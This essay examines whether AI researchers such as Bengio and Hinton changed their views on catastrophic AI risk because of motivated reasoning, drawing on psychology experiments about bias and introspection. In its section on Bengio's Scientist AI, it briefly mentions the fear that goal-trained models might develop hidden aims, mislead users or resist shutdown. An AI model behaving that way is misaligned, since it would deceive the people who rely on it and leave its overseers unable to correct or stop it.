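Andreessen suggests that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and writes that anyone who receives a salary or grant to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger in disguise. He has a point about institutions, because a research centre set up to prevent catastrophe would struggle to raise more money after announcing that there was nothing to prevent. Goldman reports that the backers of LawZero, the non-profit Bengio launched in June 2025, include the Gates Foundation but also two funders that focus on existential risk, one of them the Future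 of Life Institute.

But Andreessen applies the label too freely. Jacobs followed one of Andreessen's links and found Stanford researchers, who already had jobs, starting a project on AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Money is also a poor explanation for Bengio's warnings, since he had already passed up the better-paid jobs that most of his peers took.

Andreessen also suggests that confessing guilt can be a way of boasting. When Oppenheimer agonised over the atom bomb, the mathematician John von Neumann is supposed to have replied, "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Andreessen thinks this explains people who warn about AI while they build or fund it, and he advises readers to watch what they do. His essay links to the New York Times interview in which Hinton announced that he had left Google. But Hinton is a poor example, because he plays down his own part in AI's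 development. The remark better fits Bengio, who compared himself to someone who had unknowingly built a bomb, though Bengio changed what he did as well as what he said.

A kinder version of the guilt theory is also more plausible. Someone who fears he has helped make something terrible can recover his sense of being good by working to prevent the harm. In the dissonance experiments, subjects who had another way to feel good about themselves stopped changing their opinions to fit what they had done. Safety research may have let Bengio admit the danger without thinking of himself as a bad man. In that case it made him more honest about AI. But it also gave him a new stake in the danger being real, because if it turns out to be small, he will have abandoned his old research and frightened a lot of people for nothing.

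The obvious objection to all these theories is that hardly anyone wants to believe their grandchildren may die. Bengio wrote that it was "truly horrible" to entertain such thoughts. The wish for a pleasant conclusion can bias researchers toward dismissing the risk, but not toward accepting it.

The objection is strong but incomplete, because people can want things that go along with a frightening belief. They may want to have been right, to keep their friends' respect, or to think that no work matters more than theirs. LeCun makes this point rudely when he speaks of a superiority complex. Andreessen, more rudely still, calls concern about AI risk a cult, whose members expect the world to acknowledge one day that they were right. A more sober critic could say that a young researcher whose employer and friends all expect disaster will lose something if she doubts it aloud. An engineer whose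 colleagues laugh at "doomers" faces the same pressure in the other direction.

### Who goes into safety research

Even without wishful or fearful thinking, safety researchers could agree with one another because people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose a career in making it safe.

Suppose 1,000 young researchers study the same evidence, and 100 of them conclude that AI will probably end in catastrophe. Thirty of those 100 go into safety research, as do nine of the other 900. The safety field then has 39 members, and 77% of them expect catastrophe, compared with 10% of the original group. Nobody in this example has reasoned badly. But the 30 who expect catastrophe did so before they entered the field, and an outsider who heard the 77% figure might think that years of specialist study had convinced them.

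The imbalance among safety researchers may also grow, because those who stop worrying have less reason to stay, and those who stay hear mostly from people who agree with them. People who expect great things from AI are also more likely to build it, and surveys find researchers much more hopeful than the public about its benefits. The number of worried safety researchers or optimistic engineers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but what either group has learned since being hired may still be very valuable.

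This argument has little force against Bengio and Hinton, who chose their field decades before they warned about it. In 2019 Bengio was glad to leave safety to other people. But news coverage creates another kind of selection, because a famous scientist who comes to fear his own invention gets more attention than one who reconsiders the question and decides he was right before.

### Bengio's optimism

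Bengio wrote in 2023 that cognitive biases were "most likely still involved" in his thinking. His optimism is a good place to look for them now. In January 2026 he told Goldman that it had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because of his work at LawZero. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem, but now he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals.

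Bengio calls his proposal Scientist AI. Companies train today's leading models to pursue objectives, such as being helpful or engaging. He fears that a system trained this way may develop aims of its own, mislead its users or resist being shut down. Scientist AI would learn only to predict how the world works and to give truthful answers with probabilities attached. It would have no goals and would not try to please or persuade anyone. Scientists could use it to speed up discovery, and it could help people supervise AI agents, which act on their own.

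In 2019 Bengio believed the danger was distant and his research was good for the world, and in 2026 he believed the danger was close and his research might remove it. Both beliefs let him feel good about his work, but the newer one is more flattering because it makes the work urgently necessary as well as harmless. More people also rely on him now, including funders and a board with the historian Yuval Noah Harari on it. In the same interview he said that competition pushes AI companies to see their work as beneficial, but Goldman does not report him saying that founding a non-profit might have a similar effect.

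If Bengio was right about himself in 2019, an outsider has the same reason to check what he believes about LawZero, though not to reject it. Researchers should become more hopeful when their experiments go well, and they are usually the first to know. Bengio must also have wanted a solution just as much when he felt desperate and didn't believe he had one, so the wish alone can't explain why his belief changed. His research must have given him either good evidence or, as Kunda would suggest, enough material to make a respectable case for what he wanted to believe.

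Outsiders can find out which by looking at the research. They would need to know whether a team with no connection to LawZero could build such a system, whether it would stay truthful as it became more capable, and whether it would still have no goals once someone used it as part of an agent. The last two are hard to test, because a system with hidden goals might behave exactly like one without them. Bengio admits that few of the researchers and organisations concerned with catastrophic risk share his confidence. Their doubts deserve some weight, since they would presumably be relieved if he were right, although some have approaches of their own to promote. He also doesn't think a technical solution would be enough, because the wrong people could misuse even a safe system.

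The same check applies to Hinton's recent hopes, because he too became more optimistic around the time he was promoting his own idea, motherly AI.

### Converts away from alarm

The exact counterpart to Bengio's self-diagnosis would be testimony from someone who stopped fearing catastrophe and then said that friends, an employer or a sense of identity had kept the fear alive. Andreessen, Ng and LeCun can't give that testimony, because they are describing other people's minds. Bengio and Hinton have both grown more hopeful, but neither says that the people around him had made him too afraid.

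Coxon comes closest, although he remains alarmed. He told Mills (2026), in an interview in *Scoop*, that at times there seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help people justify pushing ahead. He was describing a fear that a group had exaggerated and used as an excuse, but the fear was of competitors, and it made people build AI faster.

Confessions by former alarmists would probably be rare even if group pressure had frightened many researchers. Bengio spoke out in 2023 because he thought that lives might depend on it. Someone who decides that the danger is remote can just take another job. If he announces that his old friends frightened each other, he may lose them, and few newspapers will want the story. He may also think that he changed his mind purely because of the evidence, and so have no bias to confess. AI has also improved so quickly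 since 2023 that fewer people may have had reason to relax. So we can't estimate how much bias there is on each side by counting the people who admit to it.

A former alarmist's confession would also need the same scrutiny as Bengio's. He might have new colleagues who were pleased to hear it.

### What the warnings cost

How much researchers sacrifice by warning of catastrophic risk has varied a great deal, though people who defend the warnings often reply that the sacrifice is too great for anyone to give them for selfish reasons.

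Hinton was 75 when he left Google. He gave up a salary, but he had sold his company to Google ten years earlier and would probably have retired before long. He had also held bleak views about AI for at least eight years without resigning. He risked his reputation, since many colleagues thought the fear of extinction was silly, but he was celebrated enough that his reputation could withstand some ridicule.

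Bengio kept his professorship but changed his research. By 2023 he had spent nearly a decade trying to make neural networks reason deliberately. Turning away from that work just when it seemed about to succeed was a sacrifice for a scientist, perhaps a larger one than Hinton's. He also had to say in public that he had been short-sighted.

Coxon's loss is the easiest to identify. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Anthropic's employees receive their shares only after six months, and he left after four, knowing when his were due. He told Mills he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which answers one of Ng's charges. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had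 worked for years and had presumably received their shares first. Coxon's answer is incomplete because he still owns shares in OpenAI. His post may have raised their value if talk of extinction impresses investors, but they may lose value if it leads to the pause he has suggested. He could not have predicted that effect when he gave up his Anthropic shares.

His post had more than 115 million views by the day after he resigned, and 150 million by 17 September. This attention could have been his real reason for resigning, as a critic might say, only if he expected it. When he resigned he could only guess at it, and most people who leave a job on principle get nothing like it. Similarly, LawZero can't explain why Bengio became alarmed, since he founded it two years afterwards.

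Later rewards can still make a view harder to abandon. Coxon's post warned that extinction could come by the end of the decade. If the evidence in 2028 suggests otherwise, he will have to disappoint a very large audience to say so. Bengio would have to disappoint his funders and his board. An outsider therefore has more reason to ask whether these men would now notice if they were wrong than to be suspicious of how they first became alarmed.

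Making a sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, but Andreessen already grants that the Baptists are sincere. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because people on the other side make sacrifices too. LeCun left Meta after twelve years, seven of them as its chief AI scientist, to start a company on the conviction that language models are a dead end. Coxon gave up his shares because he thinks much the same technology could soon be beyond anyone's control.

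## Was it bias or a fair reading of the evidence?

Anyone who discounts an expert because of a motive assumes that the motive affected what the expert believed. But the evidence before 2023 may have suggested that human-level AI was a long way off, and Bengio may have dismissed the risk for that reason, then changed his mind because the evidence changed. He could have had all the wishes he describes without their affecting his conclusions.

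### How much new timelines can explain

An unbiased researcher in 2019 might give human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years, and a 20% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. Her estimate of the overall risk would be 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. By the summer of 2023, after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4, she might raise the first figure to 90%, close to the estimate Bengio gave that August, and leave the second unchanged. Her estimate of the overall risk would then be 0.90 × 0.20, or 18%.

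These inputs are illustrative, since Bengio published no such figures in 2019, but they show that new timelines alone can multiply the risk by eighteen. The researcher used to think catastrophe was a remote possibility and now gives it about a one-in-six chance. She never believed anything because she wanted to, and she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous human-level AI would be.

The 5% is a reasonable guess at what Bengio thought. He later gave his old range as 20 to 100 years, and in his essay he said he was 90% confident in the range that replaced it. If he was equally confident in the old range and split the remaining 10% evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave a 5% chance to anything sooner than 20 years.

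It is harder to say whether 5% was a fair reading of the evidence. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2061. Spread evenly over the years, that is a little over 20% for the first 20 years. An even spread probably puts too much weight on the early years, but someone who started from 20% would have put the overall risk at 4% in 2019. A 4% chance of catastrophe within 20 years is hard to treat as a distant concern. If a wish distorted Bengio's judgement, it could have done so by helping him settle on 5% when the evidence allowed 20%.

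The size of the jump also needs explaining. Moving from 5% to 90% multiplies the odds by 171, so the unbiased researcher must think that systems as good as ChatGPT and GPT-4 were 171 times more likely to appear by 2023 if human-level AI was less than 20 years away than if it wasn't (a likelihood ratio of 171). Starting from 20%, she would need a ratio of only 36. LeCun, who thinks language models are a dead end, would presumably put the ratio far below 36.

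Unbiased people should rarely have to change their estimates so much. If a forecaster's 5% is sound, she should later reach 90% no more than about one time in eighteen. If it happened more often, her later estimates would average more than 5%, and she should have started with a higher figure. One large change is therefore some reason to suspect that the old figure was too low or the new one too high, but it doesn't prove bias. ChatGPT surprised many people besides Bengio, and people can be overconfident without wanting a particular conclusion to be true.

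### What the timelines leave unexplained

The calculation covers only 20 years. In 2019 the same researcher may have been nearly certain that human-level AI would arrive eventually. If she also thought it had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it came, her estimate of the eventual risk was already nearly 20%. On those assumptions, the events of 2023 meant that a catastrophe could come sooner, but did not make it much more likely. Her 2019 estimate would have been lower if she had assumed that a late arrival would be safer because people would have longer to prepare, but the extra time reduces the risk only if people use it to prepare.

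Bengio did not think the distant danger called for any change in his own work. He expected future AI to be quite different from anything he could study, which was a fair reason not to start designing safety mechanisms but a weaker reason not to ask what else could be done in advance. Even a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people amounts to ten million expected deaths, which would justify a good deal of preparation.

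An unbiased person might still have done nothing about the risk. People with no stake in deep learning, including nearly all politicians, prepared no more than Bengio did. People neglect other small and distant risks too, for example by putting off buying insurance when they live on a flood plain. This neglect may be a mistake, but it needn't come from wanting to believe something. So Bengio may have reasoned badly without any wish to dismiss the risk, a possibility people miss when they ask only whether he was biased or right.

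His response to Russell's book is easier to defend than it looks. Russell's argument about control affects only the chance of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives. Suppose the book doubled a reader's estimate of that chance, from 10% to 20%. A reader who gave human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years would then raise his estimate of the overall risk from 0.5% to 1%, while one who gave it a 90% chance would go from 9% to 18%. A fair-minded reader in 2019 who thought human-level AI was far off could therefore accept everything Russell wrote and conclude that the risk over the next two decades had changed little.

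But Bengio was also trying to give neural networks the deliberate reasoning they lacked, so he was working to make human-level AI arrive sooner. An astronomer who learns that a comet may hit the Earth in a century can carry on with his research, because it doesn't affect the comet's path. An unbiased person in Bengio's position ought to have noticed this difference. He might reasonably have answered that his own papers would hardly change the date, but he doesn't report having considered the question. Of all his behaviour before 2023, this seems to me the hardest to explain without some wish to avoid the subject.

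Bengio's initial search for ChatGPT's failures is much weaker evidence of bias. Anyone who thought human-level AI was unlikely to arrive soon should have suspected that the chatbot was less capable than it seemed. His tests were also sensible, because he believed that such systems lacked deliberate reasoning, and so failures of reasoning were the most informative ones he could find.

Bengio's change of mind matters more than his initial criticism of ChatGPT, as a 1987 experiment by Kunda suggests. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes how Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee criticised the research more than other people did, but they also substantially raised their estimates of their own chance of getting the disease. Their criticism alone would have made them seem much more stubborn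 than they were. Wishful thinking may likewise have made Bengio more critical of ChatGPT, but within a month or two he was changing his mind.

### Why earlier beliefs can look like wishes

Psychologists have trouble telling motivated reasoning from fair reasoning even in experiments they design themselves. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand criticise two designs that much of the research relies on. In one, experimenters describe the same study to everyone but vary whether its conclusion suits the subject's party or the other party. In the other, they give everyone the same information but vary which party's politicians they attribute it to. Researchers then attribute any difference in people's responses to motive. That inference is sound only if nothing else that affects people's reasoning changes too, and something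 usually does.

In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues discuss a 2013 study in which experimenters told Americans that a short reasoning test measured open-mindedness. Some subjects heard that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others heard that climate sceptics do. People on the left thought the test more valid in the first case, and people on the right thought it more valid in the second.

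Someone on the left may sincerely think, from what she has read and the people she has met, that climate sceptics are closed-minded. If a test ranks them as more open-minded, she has some reason to doubt the test, just as she would doubt a thermometer that read 30 degrees in a snowstorm. When the experimenters switched the result, they made it both unwelcome and surprising to her, so her answer could reflect a tendency to believe what flatters her or a reasonable doubt about the test.

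People who reason perfectly can still disagree widely if they start with different beliefs. Suppose one researcher gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years and another gives it 50%. Both see a demonstration that is three times as likely if such AI will arrive in that time as if it won't. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the first should move to about 14% and the second to 75%. An observer comparing their new estimates might wrongly accuse the first of resisting the evidence.

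Bengio wanted to believe his work was harmless, and he had also published papers arguing that systems like ChatGPT lacked ingredients needed for reasoning. Either one would have made him doubt that ChatGPT was a sign of human-level AI, so an observer watching him test it could not have told whether his doubt came from the wish or from the arguments in his papers.

Wishful thinking may also have shaped the researchers' earlier beliefs. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that a motive affecting only a person's starting belief is nearly impossible to detect with any experiment, because the person then responds to new information exactly as an unbiased person with the same belief would. They consider this kind of bias less harmful in the long term, because people with different motives will eventually agree if they see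 enough evidence.

That describes one possible history of Bengio's views well. His wishes could have lowered his estimate of the risk during the 2010s, and he could still have weighed the evidence of 2023 fairly, so his rapid change of mind doesn't prove that he had been unbiased before. Eventual agreement is also less reassuring here than in politics, because people may need to take precautions against a catastrophe before the evidence brings them to agree.

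### News with nothing to learn from it

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) avoided the problem of prior beliefs by giving people news from which an unbiased person could learn nothing and checking whether they responded to it anyway.

He asked each subject a series of questions with numerical answers. In one, he told subjects that America's murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked what it was in 2016. Subjects had to give a guess they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the answer was greater or less than their guess. The message came at random from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Subjects did not know which source had sent it and had to estimate the chance that it was True News. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of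 winning a $10 bonus.

Suppose the message is that the answer is greater than the subject's guess. True News would send it if the answer is above her guess, and Fake News would send it if the answer is below. She has just said that these are equally likely, so she has learned nothing about which source sent it. The same is true if the message is that the answer is less. Her guess already reflects any strong or peculiar beliefs she has about crime, so they give her no reason to trust one message more than the other.

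Thaler describes a motivated reasoner by adding one term to this calculation:

log-odds of True News after the message = log-odds before it + φ × (m₁ − m₀).

Here m₁ is how much the person would like the message to be true, m₀ is how much she would like it to be false, and φ is how much such wishes sway her. An unbiased person has a φ of zero, while anyone else treats the wish as further evidence.

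Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. Of the 987 Americans who passed his attention checks, 897 preferred one of the two main parties. They thought messages that suited their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The difference appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger among strong partisans. Their trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between their trust in the two kinds of political message. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new subjects and confirmed the main results.

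Thaler also asked people how well they had done in the experiment compared with others, a question that comes closer to Bengio's motive. They put more trust in messages that they had done better than they had guessed. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* also lists keeping a positive view of oneself among the goals that can distort how people judge facts. But in further work, Thaler found this bias about performance only in men, and women on average reasoned without it. So we can't assume that everyone with a self-image to protect will reason this way.

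Thaler also found that people trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on political questions. Someone who guesses too high on such a question often wants the answer to be high, and the Fake News message is that it is even higher than they guessed. So people's existing mistakes tended to match their wishes, which suggests that the wishes helped cause them. If Bengio's old timeline was a mistake, it fits this pattern, but one case is weak evidence. A wrong forecast can only be too early or too late, so it will often match a wish by chance.

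Thaler's participants trusted each piece of unwelcome political news about 5 percentage points less than neutral news, which is like dividing the odds by roughly 1.2. A distortion that small could hardly have hidden evidence as strong as Bengio took ChatGPT and GPT-4 to be. But small distortions can add up. A researcher whose fair estimate was 20% would have arrived at about 5% if he had discounted eight or nine separate pieces of evidence by this much. This is only an illustration, because Thaler's participants were answering quiz questions, not forming a view of one topic over years.

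Experiments with more informative news have given mixed results. Thaler lists three in which people responded more strongly to good news than to bad, and five that found no clear evidence of this. Tappin and colleagues ran experiments to test the popular idea that clever people are especially biased because they are better at finding excuses. In the first, 501 Americans judged political statements and then saw a signal, "TRUE" or "FALSE", which they knew was right two times out of three. Someone who was 30% sure of a statement and saw "TRUE" should have moved to 46%. The researchers found little sign that better analytic thinkers were more politically biased, and those people ended up closer to the correct figure overall. So Bengio's intelligence is no reason to think he is more prone to bias than other people.

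### Having a side to argue

Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work with ordinary arguments, which are closer to the evidence about AI than a one-word signal with a known chance of being right. So they varied the order in which people received the arguments. Two unbiased people who receive the same information should reach the same conclusion, whatever order it came in. But if a motive affects how people take in information, it should have more effect on those who had the motive first.

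In their first study, 1,500 Americans considered six real ballot proposals. They learned which party's politicians supported each proposal and read a reason for or against it, in random order. People were about 12 points more likely to say they would vote for a proposal if their own party's politicians backed it. The effect was no larger among people who learned of the endorsement before reading the reason, as would be expected if loyalty had distorted how they judged it. The results were hard to reconcile with an extra effect of even one point. People may have followed their party because they thought it usually supports good policies.

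In the second study, another 1,500 people wrote arguments about three proposals. The experimenters chose their sides at random and gave them no party cue to follow. Among people who learned their side after reading the information, those who argued in favour ended up 7.1 points more supportive than those who argued against. Among people who learned their side first, the gap was 4.7 points wider. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than people think but may arise mainly when people are arguing. They suspect that politicians and activists are more prone to it than voters.

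The first study seems to contradict Thaler, who found a bias among ordinary partisans. The topics may explain the difference. Little and Nunnari needed proposals with supporters in both parties, while Thaler asked about crime, guns and climate change, on which many people had already taken a side.

Bengio had spent decades arguing for neural networks by the time he read Russell, so he resembles the subjects who knew their position before they saw the information. But he had argued that neural networks would succeed, which should have inclined him to expect human-level AI sooner, while his wish to think his work harmless should have inclined him to expect it later. We therefore can't be sure whether his motives, taken together, would have made his timeline shorter or longer. Thaler faced a simpler version of this problem, because he could detect a bias only by assuming which answers Republicans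 and Democrats wanted to hear.

The strength of the evidence may also matter. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) compares people who average several explanations of the same data with people who adopt whichever explanation fits best. In the underlying model, a wish shifts the first group's beliefs gradually but can switch the second group from one explanation to another. The model therefore predicts that wishes have more influence when the explanations fit almost equally well. If that is right, wishes may have mattered less in 2019, when AI systems' incompetence clearly favoured long timelines, than they do in today's more evenly balanced disagreement.

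### The same evidence and different stakes

To learn whether a stake changed what AI researchers believed, we would have to compare people who had the same evidence and the same earlier beliefs but different stakes, ideally assigned at random. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola says most scholars now agree that experimenters must manipulate the motive itself, but argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. Little and Nunnari's second study comes close, though a few minutes of arguing for a ballot proposal creates a much weaker motive than a career does.

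An experiment could have tested for this bias in AI. In 2012, an experimenter would have randomly assigned several hundred mathematics graduates to careers either in deep learning or in another field, with the second group reading the same papers and using the same systems as the first. In 2019, everyone would have estimated the chance of human-level AI within 20 years and the chance of catastrophe if it came. If the deep learning group had given lower estimates of catastrophe, their stake in the field would probably have been the cause.

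A direct test for bias would keep the evidence the same and change what the researchers had to lose. Nobody can run that experiment, and nearly the reverse happened in 2023. Bengio had the same career and self-image that spring as he'd had the previous November, but he had much more evidence, and his beliefs changed. Hinton shortened his timeline while he was still working for Google. Evidence clearly mattered to both men, and any bias they had delayed their response to the new evidence by a few months at most. But someone with less to lose might have changed his mind sooner, perhaps years before ChatGPT, and we can't tell from the two men's histories whether that's true.

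The nearest historical comparison is between AI researchers and informed outsiders before 2023. Khatchadourian noticed in 2015 that the people who saw no problem mostly worked in AI. He also reported that outsiders such as the physicist Stephen Hawking were alarmed, and that the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit thought Bostrom's book important. Bill Gates said of those who weren't worried, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" This is roughly the pattern we would expect if researchers' stakes had biased them.

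But the two groups did not have the same evidence. Researchers saw every day how weak their systems were, and had good reason to trust that experience when they estimated how soon human-level AI would come. The experience was much less useful for judging what would happen afterwards, since nobody had built a machine cleverer than people. On that question a philosopher might have been as well informed as an engineer, so a disagreement about it would be better evidence of bias than a disagreement about timing.

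The outsiders also had stakes in the question. Bostrom directed an institute that studied threats to humanity's future, and since the 1990s he had belonged to a movement that expected technology to transform the species. Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher, told Khatchadourian that the fear of AI was religious, a matter of "people turning to metaphysics to cope with the human condition". Lanier may have been unfair, but Bostrom was not a disinterested observer. These outsiders were also famous people who had spoken up, and an economist who read Bostrom's book and was unconcerned would not have appeared in the article. Not everyone inside the field dismissed the danger, as Russell's book and Hinton's bleak remarks about control show.

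A better comparison group would be statisticians or neuroscientists who followed deep learning closely but did not depend on its success. If they too had given human-level AI about a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years, we would not need wishful thinking to explain why Bengio thought it was far away. If they had agreed with AI researchers about the timing but thought human-level AI was much more likely to cause a catastrophe, the researchers' stake in the field would be a likely reason for the difference. Estimates that such people wrote down before 2023 would be better evidence than Bengio's later recollections of his own thinking.

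## Can people tell why they once held a belief?

The only direct evidence that motivated reasoning shaped Bengio's earlier beliefs is his own account. Anyone who relies on it assumes that he knows why he once thought catastrophe was remote. Psychologists have often tested whether people know the causes of their own judgements, and many of their subjects did not.

### Explaining one's own judgements

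In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. People readily explain why they like someone or took a job, but in Nisbett and Wilson's view they infer these explanations from general ideas about what usually causes such feelings and choices, much as a stranger would.

In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

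In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and the other half saw him being rigid and distrustful. Most who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, while most who saw the warm version found them attractive. So their opinion of the man had influenced their opinion of these features. But the students who disliked him insisted that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him. A researcher could make the same mistake about his career, saying that he felt good about his work because the dangers were remote, when feeling good about it had made them seem remote.

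Bengio says he was influenced, so the experiments in which people reported influences that had no effect are more relevant to him. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of the students who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Other students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no measurable difference to the emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the shorter version then saw the description and guessed how it would have affected them. Their guesses were extremely close to what readers of the full version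 had reported.

The first group apparently knew no more about their reactions than people who were guessing. Bengio's explanation of his own past could also be a guess, because someone else could have come up with it. Turing and Russell had both explained other people's views in similar ways before 2023. Bengio may have remembered being reluctant to look at the danger, or he may have asked himself in 2023 how an intelligent man could have missed something so important and settled on the most plausible answer.

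A plausible answer can still be correct. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to identify the real cause of their own responses when that cause is noticeable and plausible. A strong wish to think well of one's life's work fits that description better than the position of stockings on a table, which influenced shoppers' choices in one of their studies.

People can also be wrong about what changed their minds. In a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. When he asked how they got the idea, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one, and all of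 them credited that instead. In 2023 Bengio credited ChatGPT and GPT-4 with changing his mind, and in 2026 he credited the thought of his children's future. Both may have played a part, but we can't tell from his sincerity how large either part was.

Nisbett and Wilson say that their studies can't show that people are never accurate. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people turned out to be no better than the subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. Others may have been right that something else mattered more to them. Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly couldn't report. A reanalysis of Nisbett and Nancy Bellows's related experiment found clear evidence that its subjects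 knew something about what had influenced them.

The subjects were also explaining a single reaction to something they cared little about, seconds or minutes after they had it, whereas Bengio was explaining years of thought about his own career. He had many more occasions to notice himself avoiding the topic of AI risk, but also much more time to forget them.

### Remembering an old opinion

To explain an old belief, a person also has to remember what it was. In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman tested how well American high-school students could do this. The students gave their opinions on 30 issues, including busing, the policy of taking children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to integrate the schools racially. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in groups of three who agreed about it. A fourth student, secretly working for the experimenters, argued persistently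 for the opposite view. Most of those who had supported busing ended up against it.

The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original answers, and warned them that they would check. Students in a control group remembered theirs accurately. The students who had turned against busing remembered, on average, having been against it all along. None of the students in the discussions said the discussions had changed anyone's position. Most thought they had learned more about the issue or found new support for what they already believed.

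Bengio says that he changed his mind and roughly when, so he has not made this mistake. He could still have made a smaller version of it. He recalls that in 2019 he considered existential risk worthy of some attention, but because he now thinks about the risk constantly, he might easily remember having been more concerned than he was.

Bengio gave a less flattering account in his autumn 2023 interview with Obsolete. He said that if someone had asked him ten or perhaps five years earlier whether AI smarter than people would be dangerous, he "might have said" that researchers would just build it to do what they wanted. The two accounts are compatible, because five years earlier he had not yet read Russell's book. But people say "might have said" when they are reconstructing an opinion rather than remembering a conversation. If Bengio has to reconstruct what he thought, he probably also has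 to reconstruct why he thought it.

### Seeing bias in other people

Elliot Aronson, a leading researcher on cognitive dissonance, told Nisbett and Wilson that when he explained the theory to his subjects after an experiment, they typically found it very plausible and thought that many of the other subjects had reasoned that way, but that they themselves had not.

Twenty-five years later, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) measured this tendency in *The Bias Blind Spot*. They described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, including taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and that of the average American at 6.75. Stanford students might reasonably think that they reason better than most people, so the next year's class compared themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, with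 average ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates.

Both classes in these surveys admitted to some bias, rating themselves slightly above the scale's midpoint of 5, which meant "somewhat". Bengio says that cognitive biases are probably still at work in his thinking, as they are in most people's. Most Stanford students would admit the same, which is easier than admitting bias in a particular judgement.

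Pronin and colleagues also tested this by asking 91 students to rate themselves against other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness. Overall, 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that 70–80% of people overrate themselves in this way, and said how accurate they thought their own ratings had been. Only 19 of the 79 said their ratings had been too favourable. Most thought their ratings had been accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

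In another study, pairs of students took a made-up test of social intelligence. The experimenters randomly told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the good score considered the test more valid. Those 30 students then rated how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. On average, they rated the influence at 4.30 out of 7 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves. Most of this gap came from the students who had done well, who thought their partners were criticizing the test because of their bad scores. The students who had done badly saw almost as much bias in themselves as in their partners.

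*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) gives two main explanations for the blind spot besides the wish to look good. People look inward for signs of their own bias, but bias mostly operates outside awareness, so they find none and conclude that they are unbiased. They also believe that they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased. Other researchers have since found the blind spot in children as well as adults, according to *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022).

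If people usually deny particular biases, Bengio's admission that he didn't want to look in uncomfortable places is unusual and seems to deserve some credit. But the blind spot has an exception that fits his case. The second Stanford class thought they were as prone as their classmates, if not more so, to procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). These failings are hard to overlook for long, for example when a deadline passes and the work isn't done. Pronin and colleagues say that people also come to recognise wishful thinking after the event, such as when they have vouched for an unreliable friend.

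ChatGPT showed Bengio that his timeline was wrong, and it would have done so whether or not he had wanted the timeline to be right. He was also describing his past self. People find it easier to see bias in someone they disagree with, and by the summer of 2023 Bengio disagreed with his own views from 2019.

### Running down an earlier self

Anne Wilson and Michael Ross (not the Wilson and Ross of the studies above) propose in *From chump to champ* (2001) that people criticise their distant past selves to keep a high opinion of themselves, since this makes the present self look improved. Across six studies, participants were more critical of their distant past selves than of their current ones. In one study this was so even though ratings from the time showed no improvement. Participants also thought they had improved more than their acquaintances or siblings had over the same period.

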